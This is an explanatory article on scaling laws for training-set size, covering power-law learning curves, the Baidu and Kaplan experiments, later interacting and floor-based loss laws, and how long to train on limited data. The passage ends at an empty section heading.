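# Scaling Laws for Dataset Size and the Choice of Training Budgets Across Data Subsets

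## What does it mean for error to fall as a power law of dataset size?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a trained model's performance to the resources used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual resources as the number of parameters in the model and the time, data and computing power used in training. Developers fit these formulas to many cheap training runs, then use them to plan an expensive one.

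The simplest scaling law concerns only dataset size. Over a wide range of sizes, a neural network's error on new examples falls by roughly the same percentage each time the training set doubles. This relationship is a power law. The training budget depends on the percentage, which varies a good deal between kinds of data. More data is clearly worth buying if each doubling cuts error by 20 per cent, but may not be at 4 per cent.

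### The basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in many small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. N is the number of parameters.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the OpenAI study from which much of the later work on language starts. It used about 16 billion words of web text, split into about 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

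Loss measures how badly a model predicts. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that guessed evenly among 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, while a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the right token. Other tasks use other measures, such as the share of images a network misclassifies.

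Developers compute these scores on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Otherwise a network could score well by memorising its training examples. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens. Error on held-out data is called the generalisation error.

An epoch is one complete pass over the training set. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. So C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. In a single epoch, D is also the number of distinct tokens. If a run repeats its data, D is larger than the number of distinct tokens, and a learning curve plots error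 against the number of distinct tokens.

### The curve and its formula

A learning curve plots generalisation error against training set size. Each point comes from a separate model trained from scratch on that amount of data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve as an average over all possible training sets of each size, because a single sample can be unusually good or bad. It reserves the term "training curve" for a plot of one model's error at each step of training, though many practitioners call both plots learning curves.

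The usual formula is

error = a · D^(−b) + floor

Error that falls as a power law of dataset size D follows the equation error = a · D^(−b) + floor, where a sets the height of the curve, b sets how quickly error falls as D grows, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the floor is small enough to ignore, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log a − b · log D. Researchers therefore plot learning curves with logarithmic scales on both axes, which turns a power law into a straight line with slope −b. Changing a moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If the floor is too large to ignore, the line bends and flattens as D grows.

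If error is proportional to D^(−b), where D is the dataset size, doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting size. Kaplan and colleagues fitted b = 0.095 to the loss of language models on web text, so each doubling removes about 6 per cent of the loss. A loss of 3 nats would fall to 2.81, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 5 to 6 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, or about 1,500 times as much for b = 0.095. Their experiments ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, a factor of about 1,000, which by this formula is not quite enough to halve the loss. With b = 0.35, a value typical of image classification, a doubling removes 22 per cent of the error and a halving takes about 7 times as much data.

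These calculations change if the loss has a floor. Suppose the loss is 3 nats, of which 2 are floor and the remaining 1 follows a power law with b = 0.35. Doubling the data then reduces the loss to about 2.78, a fall of 7 per cent. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two points would give an exponent of about 0.11. Comparing exponents is therefore risky without checking whether each fit allowed for a floor.

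### What theory had predicted

Theorists studied learning curves long before anyone trained large networks, and they mostly arrived at exponents of 0.5 or 1. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) shows that, for a class of models of limited flexibility, the error above that of the best model in the class shrinks with high probability at least as fast as D^(−0.5). If the class contains a model that makes no errors, the rate improves to D^(−1), apart from a logarithmic factor. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the same two exponents as typical of models with a fixed, finite number of dimensions.

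An exponent of 0.5 arises, for example, when someone estimates a coin's probability of heads by counting. For a fair coin, the estimate is off by about 0.04 on average after 100 tosses and by about 0.004 after 10,000, so 100 times as much data reduces the error by a factor of ten.

Depending on which of these exponents applies, halving the error takes either four times or twice as much data. These guarantees are worst-case bounds, though, and are often too loose to be useful for real networks. They also assume that the class of models stays fixed as the data grow. Engineers normally enlarge the model along with the dataset, so the effect on error had to be determined by experiment.

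### The Baidu experiments

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu ran that experiment on a large scale in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used roughly 50 years of processor time to trace learning curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

Each time, they shuffled a large dataset so that any piece of it would resemble the whole. They then cut random subsets, roughly doubling the size at each step (0.1 per cent of the data, 0.2 per cent, 0.4 per cent and so on), until the largest was at least several hundred times the size of the smallest. They scored every model on a single held-out set that shared no examples with any subset.

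They took a leading architecture of the day (the layout of a network's layers and connections), trained smaller and larger versions of it on each subset, and kept the version with the lowest held-out error for that subset. They used the size of the best model on one subset to estimate the best size for the next, then searched around that estimate. In most cases they also tried different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and different batch sizes, the number of examples used in each step.

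The search matters because a model of fixed size stops improving for reasons unrelated to the data. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while a network with 87 million stayed close to the trend up to much larger datasets. In translation, two networks of fixed size followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The curve through the best model at each data size stayed straight up to larger datasets, and its exponent was only 0.128.

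The table gives the exponents for these best-model curves. Its last two columns are calculated from the exponents, assuming the floor is negligible.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Error after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 | × 0.96 | about 36,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | × 0.94 | about 1,600 times |
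| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | 0.128 | × 0.92 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | × 0.81 | about 10 times |
| Image classification | wrong first guess | 0.309 | × 0.81 | about 9 times |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | 0.350 | × 0.78 | about 7 times |
| Image classification | right class not in top five guesses | 0.488 | × 0.71 | about 4 times |

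Only the exponent in the last row is close to the 0.5 of classical theory. The three image rows cover the same family of networks on the same images but use different error measures, so the exponent depends on the measure as well as on the data. Small differences between domains that use different measures therefore mean little, but the gap between text and images is far too large for the choice of measure to explain all of it.

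The size of the best model also grew more slowly than the dataset. Doubling the data multiplied the best model's parameter count by about 1.6 for most of the word-level language models and by about 1.5 for image classifiers.

### Better designs moved the curve and kept its slope

Within a domain, the exponent hardly changed when Hestness and colleagues changed the network. Word-level models of three different designs had almost exactly the same exponent, and two very different speech systems had exponents within about 1 per cent of each other. On character-level text, they compared two optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter updates. The exponents were 0.094 and 0.095, and the better optimiser, Adam, lowered the whole curve by about 5 per cent.

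A shift of that size is equivalent to a large increase in data because the slope is so shallow. With an exponent of 0.095, lowering the loss by 5 per cent through data alone takes about 1.7 times as much data.

According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), most researchers still assume that a change of architecture alters the height of the error curve but not its exponent. The newer optimiser Muon fits this pattern, since it saves about 40 per cent of the compute at every scale, which shifts the curve without changing its exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) likewise treats Muon as a constant-factor speed-up over Adam. In a one-layer toy model, *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds that the optimiser affects how much progress the model makes per step but does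 not increase how much it can learn from each sample.

Some evidence suggests that engineering can change the slope too. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how error falls with model size in random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. The exponent was about 0.12 with plain gradient descent and about 0.31 with a more elaborate method. They leave open whether anything similar happens in large language models. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where designs that respect the symmetries of physical space have steeper slopes. For language models, it still seems reasonable to plan as if the data fixed the slope and engineering could change only the height of the error curve.

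### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues divide real learning curves into a small-data region, a power-law region and an irreducible-error region. On log-log axes, the curves are straight only in the middle region.

In the small-data region a model does no better than guessing. Their clearest case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained on 1 to 800 images per class, and below roughly 25 per class, or about 25,000 images in total, the networks stayed near chance, which is a top-1 error of 99.9 per cent and a cross-entropy of 6.9 nats. Their training method may be part of the reason. They had switched off the usual measures against overfitting, and they warn that a badly tuned network can stay at chance even when it has enough data for the power law to hold.

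In the power-law region, each doubling of the dataset reduces error by the same percentage. In the irreducible-error region, error levels off near a floor that more data cannot lower. Part of this floor is real uncertainty, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next, and part comes from faults such as mislabelled examples. Hestness and colleagues saw this last region only in toy problems, and none of their four real applications had reached it. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) uses the same three-part description for data very different from text and photographs.

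The middle region may be a power law or just another slowly falling curve that looks like one. Novikov writes that a power law plus a floor describes the overwhelming majority of problems. Viering and Loog are more cautious, objecting that Hestness and colleagues tested no competing formula, reported no measure of fit, and got a straight line only after heavy tuning at each data size. In one study of decision trees that they review, at least one formula fit well on 86 datasets, and the best was an exponential on 64 of these and a power law on 13. They count later work on deep networks as somewhat stronger evidence for the power law because it covers many more orders of magnitude, but they still consider the power law only a good candidate. A good candidate is enough for estimating how much the next doubling of the dataset will reduce error, but a forecast across a factor of 1,000 depends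 much more on having the right formula.

### Adding model size to the formula

The Baidu method needs a fresh search for the best model at every data size, including the largest and most expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tried to do without it by fitting one formula to data and model size together:

error = a · D^(−b) + c · N^(−k) + floor

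The new term, with its own coefficient c and exponent k, is the error from having too small a model. The larger of the first two terms is the bottleneck. If the model term dominates, more data will barely help, as seemed to happen when the speech curves at Baidu levelled off. A further adjustment keeps the error at the level of guessing when the model or the dataset is tiny.

They fitted this to six image datasets and three text datasets, with one fixed training recipe for each and 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size. On runs left out of the fit, the predictions were off by less than 1 per cent on average, with a standard deviation below 5 per cent. They then used only runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data to predict the larger runs. The average error of these predictions was 4.5 per cent on ImageNet and 0.5 per cent on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia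 articles. Extrapolation failed when the small runs did little better than guessing, because such runs give no information about the slope.

Their exponent for dataset size on ImageNet is 0.75, compared with the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found for the same measure of error. The training recipes differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the formulas used to fit the data. The joint fit includes a separate term for model size and a floor of just under 20 per cent error, whereas Hestness and colleagues fitted a straight line on log-log axes, with neither.

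Such a floor can appear even when zero error is possible, so it doesn't show that the photographs themselves limit accuracy. Rosenfeld (2021) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*. He split CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into two parts, trained a "teacher" network on one, and used it to relabel the other. He then trained "student" networks of various sizes on the relabelled images. The larger students could in principle have copied the teacher exactly, but their error still levelled off, both as the students grew and as the data grew.

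## What did Kaplan and colleagues find about data and model size together?

Kaplan and colleagues put data and model size into one equation, in which the benefit of extra data depends on the model's size. By their equation, a hundredfold increase in data does little for a language model with 10 million parameters and a great deal for one with a billion. The formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which appeared after Kaplan and colleagues had finished their experiments, adds separate terms for data and model size, so extra data helps a small network as much as a large one.

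### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. They used the full dataset and subsets as small as a thousandth of it, with models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

Their parameter count, N, leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token of the vocabulary and each position in the text into a list of numbers. In a small network, these tables hold most of the parameters. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its vocabulary table. They left the embeddings out because the loss then followed a single clean trend. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes a later disagreement about how to split compute between model size and data largely to this choice.

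For a given parameter count N, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found a similar result on a much smaller dataset of 100 million tokens, where two networks of about 170 million parameters, one with 6 layers and one with 24, reached losses of 3.92 and 3.86. So N alone can represent a network's design reasonably well.

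A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens. That is nearly six passes over the full dataset, and would be about 600 passes over a subset of 220 million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues limited overfitting with dropout, which switches off a random 10 per cent of the network's internal values at each step, and early stopping, which ends a run once the held-out loss stops falling. Because runs repeated the data, D in their formulas counts each token in the dataset once, however many times a run went through it.

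It is important to vary model size and dataset size independently, because if every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, the two terms of a scaling law rise and fall together and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 1,900 small language models in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. In 97.3 per cent of comparisons, fits to runs whose two sizes were chosen freely predicted held-out runs better than fits to runs restricted to a set of fixed ratios. They also checked 24 published designs, and 13 failed their test for whether the two terms can be separated.

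### Three laws, each with one scarce resource

Kaplan and colleagues first fitted a separate power law to each resource. They measured compute in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| Scarce resource | Loss | What must be plentiful or well chosen | Loss after doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | data, and enough training to converge | × 0.95 |
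| Dataset size, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | a large model, with early stopping | × 0.94 |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | data, with the best model size and small enough batches | × 0.97 |

Each law holds only when no other factor limits performance. The compute law, for example, assumes that the budget is already divided well between model size and training time. The returns are also small. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16 per cent, in data by 20 per cent, and in compute by 11 per cent.

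The evidence behind the three laws is uneven. The parameter law covers six orders of magnitude and the compute law eight, but the data law covers only a little over two. The data law also rests on a single network with 36 layers, a width of 1,280 and about 700 million parameters. For the parameter law, Kaplan and colleagues compared the power law with alternatives such as a logarithm, which the Baidu group had not done. The power law fit clearly better, though they judged this by eye and not with a statistical test.

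### Building the joint law

The joint law is

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data, and N_c and D_c are constants that set the scale. Kaplan and colleagues chose this form on three principles.

A change of vocabulary should only multiply every loss by the same factor, and the formula can fit this exactly with different values of N_c and D_c. For example, if a new way of splitting text into tokens raised every loss by 10 per cent, multiplying N_c by about 3.5 and D_c by about 2.5 would account for it. The values of the two constants therefore have no deeper meaning.

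The joint law should also reduce to the single-resource laws at the extremes. As D grows without limit, D_c/D goes to zero and the loss becomes [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D)]^α_D, which simplifies to the parameter law, (N_c/N)^α_N. As N grows without limit, the model term goes to zero and the loss becomes the data law, (D_c/D)^α_D.

The third principle is that, for a fixed model and a very large dataset, the extra loss from finite data should shrink in proportion to 1/D (strictly, it should have a series expansion in whole-number powers of 1/D). The argument is that overfitting comes from noise in the sample of training text, and the variance of that noise falls as 1/D. Kaplan and colleagues thought this principle much weaker than the other two. It assumes that sampling noise outweighs other sources of error, such as imperfect optimisation, and without empirical confirmation they "would not be very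 confident of its applicability". The principle is also why the formula raises D to the power of 1 but N to a fractional power. A symmetrical version was possible, but it needed a fifth constant.

Kaplan and colleagues justified the formula mainly by how well it fitted their runs. Fitting all the runs together gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. They call the fit excellent, except on the smallest subset, which had 22 million tokens.

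### A worked example

For a network with 100 million parameters and a dataset of 22 billion tokens, roughly the whole of WebText2, the model term is 640,000^0.738, or about 19,200, and the data term is about 820. Raising their sum to the power of 0.103 gives a loss of 2.77 nats. With a billion parameters, the model term drops to about 3,500 while the data term stays at 820, and the loss falls to 2.37 nats. This raises the typical probability of the right token from about 6 to 9 per cent.

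If the dataset is cut to 220 million tokens, the data term is about 82,000, much larger than the model term at either model size. The loss is 3.28 with 100 million parameters and 3.22 with a billion, so making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.06 nats, compared with 0.40 on the larger dataset.

The table extends the calculation to other sizes. Its last row and column show the formula's limits, which are well outside anything Kaplan and colleagues trained.

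| Dataset size in tokens | 10 million parameters | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 3.49 | 3.28 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 2.2 billion | 3.32 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 2.53 |
| 22 billion | 3.29 | 2.77 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 3.29 | 2.76 | 2.32 | 0 |

Increasing the dataset from 220 million to 22 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.20 for the smallest of these models, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.85 for the largest. If the loss were the sum of a data term and a model-size term, these three reductions would be equal.

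The joint law also casts some doubt on the single-resource data law, which was fitted to a 700-million-parameter network. The joint law predicts that this network's loss is within 0.02 nats of an unlimited model's on a dataset of 220 million tokens, but 2.42 nats against 2.00 on the full dataset. The network's limited size would therefore have slowed the fall in loss as the dataset grew, which is probably part of the reason the data exponent was 0.095 when fitted alone and 0.103 in the joint fit. Kaplan and colleagues call this difference very slight, which is true within their range, but it becomes large over a long extrapolation. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data with the lower exponent and about 840 times as much with the higher one.

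### Does the interaction hold up?

Most later work dropped the interaction. The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model it produced, returned to a sum of a model term, a data term and a floor, which became the standard form. In 2026 three groups found that this form is incomplete.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, at Meta, took a large grid of training runs from an earlier study called Farseer and estimated how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. In any additive law the change is exactly zero. They found that it was non-zero throughout the grid, and mostly in the direction that the table above would suggest: scaling both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains. They then proposed a formula that has both older ones as special cases:

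L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Here A and B are scale constants and E is the floor. Setting k to 1 gives the additive law. Setting k to α_D, β to 1 and E to 0 gives the law of Kaplan and colleagues. The new formula was fitted to the Farseer runs and to a grid run for the same study. The best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, with the largest gains where a small model had a lot of data or the reverse. The interaction was weaker on a set of runs on computer code and on the original Chinchilla measurements, where k was between 0.77 and 0.90 and the new formula did about as well as the additive one.

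Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found much the same with models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They held out the largest model and predicted its loss from the smaller ones, with a typical error of 0.017 nats for the additive law and 0.006 nats for the interacting law (k = 0.41).

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to the original set-up in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They fixed the number of distinct tokens at between 100 and 400 million and trained each model on them for as many passes as helped. The loss gap between a small dataset and a larger one widened as the model grew from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas an additive law requires the gap to stay constant.

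The next table sets the fitted exponents side by side, all in the notation of the general formula.

| Fit | k | α (model size) | β (data) | Floor, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.103 | 0.74 | 1, by assumption | none |
| Chinchilla, as Pearce and Song give it | 1, by assumption | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 1.14 |
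| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.03 |

None of the newer fits has a β close to 1, so the principle that Kaplan and colleagues trusted least looks wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because D in the newer fits counts the tokens that a run processed, whereas theirs counts the distinct tokens in a dataset that a run may have used many times. The newer formula also has a floor, which changes every other number in the fit. The interaction between data and model size has held up, but not in the exact form they gave it.

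### The missing floor

The loss of zero in the corner of the worked table is impossible, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this at the scales they tested and left an irreducible-loss term out of the fit.

A fit can be very good without a floor. Videau and colleagues point out that a floor and an outer exponent below 1 both flatten the curve as scale increases, so either can fit the data in place of the other until the runs get close to the floor, and none of theirs did. This is why the floors in the table range from 0.03 to 1.69. Videau and colleagues say they do not take their lowest value as evidence that the floor has vanished.

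Leaving out the floor makes the exponents look small. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076 and 0.103, apply to the whole loss, while Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28 apply only to the part above 1.69 nats. A law without a floor will also predict too low a loss at some scale, though these fits don't show where. Most later work includes a floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) subtracts a fitted floor for each of several kinds of data but shows only the full loss for language. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* uses a floor of 1.25 in all its loss laws.

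### How much data a model needs to avoid overfitting

People often judge overfitting by the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on held-out data. Kaplan and colleagues found that this gap greatly overstates the harm. They measured instead how much worse a model's held-out loss was than the loss it would have had with unlimited data, and took the full WebText2 as a stand-in for unlimited. Dividing the joint law by its own unlimited-data limit gives the penalty as a fraction of the loss:

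penalty = [1 + (N/N_c)^0.74 · D_c/D]^0.103 − 1

The penalty depends on model size N and dataset size D only through the ratio N^0.74/D, so it stays the same if the dataset grows in proportion to N^0.74. A model with eight times the parameters therefore needs a little under 5 times the data (8^0.74) for the same penalty.

To get an actual number of tokens, they needed to decide how small a penalty is negligible. Identical runs that start from different random numbers end with losses that differ by roughly 0.02, so they used that as the threshold. The penalty formula reaches 0.02 when the bracket equals about 1.21, which works out at D ≈ 5,500 · N^0.74. They round this to

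D ≳ 5 × 10^3 · N^0.74

By this rule, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 4 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion, almost exactly the size of WebText2. The number of tokens needed per parameter therefore falls from about 42 to 23. The largest networks, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have needed about 31 billion tokens, and they did overfit mildly. The rule estimates only how much data keeps overfitting negligible. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that it does not show how to train with the least compute.

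In the Baidu experiments, doubling the dataset multiplied the size of the best model by 1.5 or 1.6, so a model twice as large went with about three times as much data. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, it needs only 1.7 times as much. They note the contradiction but don't explain it. Much of it probably arises because the two groups asked different questions. The Baidu group looked for the model size with the lowest error on each dataset, and a larger model could do worse. In the joint law a larger model is never worse, so there is no best size, only a size beyond which the gains are tiny.

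### Larger models need fewer examples

A larger model also reaches any given loss with less data. By the joint law, a network with 100 million parameters needs between 6 and 7 billion distinct tokens to reach 2.8 nats, and one with a billion parameters needs slightly less than 1 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they counted the examples each network had to process during training to reach a fixed loss. The smallest network that could reach that loss needed almost 100 times as many examples as a very large one.

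This saves data but not necessarily compute, because a network ten times larger does ten times as much arithmetic on each token. Still, the finding contradicts the common intuition that a model with more parameters needs more examples to fit them. It led Kaplan and colleagues to suggest that "big models may be more important than big data", but later work on compute budgets largely reversed that advice.

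### One recipe for every size

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no solid theory behind any of the laws, and they call the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious". They tuned the learning rate but say they might have neglected some other setting that affects scaling. They also used 10 per cent dropout for every combination of model and dataset, without checking whether a different amount, or another way of discouraging overfitting, would change the results.

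The last of these has turned out to matter most. Ten per cent dropout was probably too much where data were plentiful. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained language models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters that saw each token once. Those with 30 per cent dropout had a higher final loss than those with none. They found the same for 10 per cent dropout in a different type of model, which fills in masked words. The comparison isn't exact, because even Kaplan and colleagues' full-dataset runs on WebText2 could repeat the data nearly six times.

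When data were scarce, the usual precautions against overfitting were too weak. On small fixed subsets, Kaplan and colleagues saw performance stop improving and overfitting begin as the models grew. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, saw the same on 200 million tokens of web text. With a standard amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing large, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The joint law cannot reproduce this rise in loss, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows.

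The rise went away when Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size. The loss then fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the standard value. The loss approached a limit of about 3.43 nats, and its distance from that limit shrank roughly as 1/N, faster than the N^(−0.74) in the joint law. The 1/N exponent is rough because they fitted three constants to only four model sizes. But the direction is clear enough to treat 5 × 10^3 · N^0.74 as the data requirement of one untuned recipe, and a lab that retunes for each size can probably train larger models on the same data without the loss rising.

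## What changes when the training set is small, and what can small subsets predict?

Retuning lets a larger model keep improving on a small dataset, but the loss still approaches a limit that depends on the data. Near that limit, more parameters and training steps stop helping. A learning curve can also be flat when there is very little data, because a network of any size then does no better than guessing.

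Comparing a network's held-out loss with the loss from pure guessing usually shows whether the network is short of data or has not yet learned anything. Pure guessing gives a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is about 10.8 nats for the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used. Their larger networks were far below that level on 220 million tokens, so they had learned a great deal and were short of data. An image classifier with 99.9 per cent error on 1,000 classes has learned nothing yet, and its flat curve gives no information about how fast error will fall once the dataset grows.

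Hestness and colleagues warned that the second case can also come from poor training. They often needed smaller batches for smaller datasets, and their image classifiers needed at least 3.4 million parameters even on the smallest subsets. They left open how to tell in advance whether a subset is large enough to learn from.

### The subset on which the joint law failed

The joint law fitted every dataset size that Kaplan and colleagues tried except the smallest, made by cutting WebText2 1,024-fold to about 22 million tokens. With batches of 524,000 tokens, one epoch on this subset took about 40 parameter updates, so a full run of 250,000 steps would have repeated the data about 6,000 times. Overfitting began very early. They suggested that such a tiny dataset may be a different regime for language modelling and acknowledged that they had not studied small datasets thoroughly.

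The guessing level can't explain the failure. For a network with 100 million parameters, the joint law predicts a loss of 4.07 nats on 22 million tokens, and its prediction reaches the guessing level of 10.8 nats only when the dataset shrinks to about 1,600 tokens. The training recipe is a more likely cause. The standard schedule raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, which is more than 70 passes through this subset. Some of these networks may have started to overfit before the learning rate reached its full value.

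### How long to train on each subset

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the step at which a run on limited data should stop. They began with a formula for training on unlimited data, in which the loss of a network after S steps is

L(N, S) = L(N, ∞) + (S_c/S)^α_S

L(N, ∞) is the loss the network would eventually reach, and the second term is the extra loss that further training would remove. S is the number of steps a run would need with very large batches. The fit gave S_c ≈ 2,100 and α_S ≈ 0.76.

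They then assumed that a run on a limited dataset follows the same curve until overfitting sets in. This roughly matched a series of networks with 300 million parameters: the held-out loss on each subset usually tracked the loss of a run with unrestricted data and then broke away. If the run stops at that point with a loss of L(N, D), where D is the size of the dataset, then

L(N, D) − L(N, ∞) = (S_c/S_stop)^α_S

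and solving for S_stop gives

S_stop ≳ S_c / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/α_S)

The result is a lower bound because held-out loss falls more slowly on limited data, so a real run needs more steps to reach its lowest held-out loss. The quantity in brackets is the penalty for limited data, and the smaller it is, the later the run should stop.

The table applies the bound to losses from the joint law. It converts the steps to batches of 524,000 tokens using the batch-size correction that Kaplan and colleagues fitted.

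| Dataset size in tokens | Parameters | Penalty in nats | Minimum steps before stopping | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 100 million | 0.51 | 11,800 | 28 |
| 220 million | 1 billion | 0.90 | 5,900 | 14 |
| 2.2 billion | 100 million | 0.10 | 148,000 | 35 |
| 2.2 billion | 1 billion | 0.31 | 48,500 | 12 |

For a given network, ten times as much data allows roughly ten times as many steps, so the number of passes over the data changes little. If the network is ten times larger, training should stop after a third to a half as many passes. On the full dataset, the bound on steps for the smaller network is nearly 3 million, far more than the 250,000 that Kaplan and colleagues ran. This fits their observation that networks of this size did not overfit on the full dataset.

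These figures are only good enough for planning. When the penalty is small, the bound is very sensitive to it. In the third row, changing the penalty by 0.02 nats, the usual difference between identical runs, changes the bound by between a fifth and a third. The pass counts also come from a single training recipe with 10 per cent dropout. A lab can use the bound to decide how many steps to reserve for each subset, then keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the lowest held-out loss.

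### A law that levels off at guessing

The standard form since Chinchilla, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, cannot describe small datasets. As D shrinks, B/D^β grows without limit, so the predicted loss eventually exceeds that of random guessing. The form also predicts that a larger model always does better, which rules out overfitting. Finally, it uses D for both the number of distinct tokens and the number of tokens processed.

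Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a replacement that deals with all three problems. With U for the number of distinct examples and D for the number processed, repeats included, it is

L = E + (L0 − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c · N^γ/U^δ

L0 is the loss from guessing. It is set by the task rather than fitted, and equals 2.30 nats for recognising ten digits and 7.60 for a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The three terms of h account for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and too few distinct examples for a model of that size. Because h/(1 + h) lies between 0 and 1, the loss stays between E and L0. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h, and for a single pass with little overfitting the law reduces to the Chinchilla form. L is the lowest held-out loss during a run, so the law assumes early stopping.

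In one experiment, they trained transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The constants fitted to that experiment give h ≈ 1.69 and a predicted loss of 5.1 nats for a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that makes 5,000 passes over 10,000 tokens. Multiplying L0 − E by h alone would give 12.2 nats, far worse than guessing.

The new law also gives a best model size for a fixed dataset. With unlimited training, the middle term of h disappears. The first term falls as N grows and the last one rises, so their sum is lowest at

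N* = [α · a · U^δ / (γ · c)]^(1/(α + γ))

In their experiment on handwritten digits, the best network for 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters. Exponents fitted to a published set of language-model runs with repeated data imply that the best size grows as U^0.72. This is close to the exponent of 0.7 that the Baidu group found for word-level language models, but the fit is uncertain enough that the match could be a coincidence.

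### How well the new law predicts

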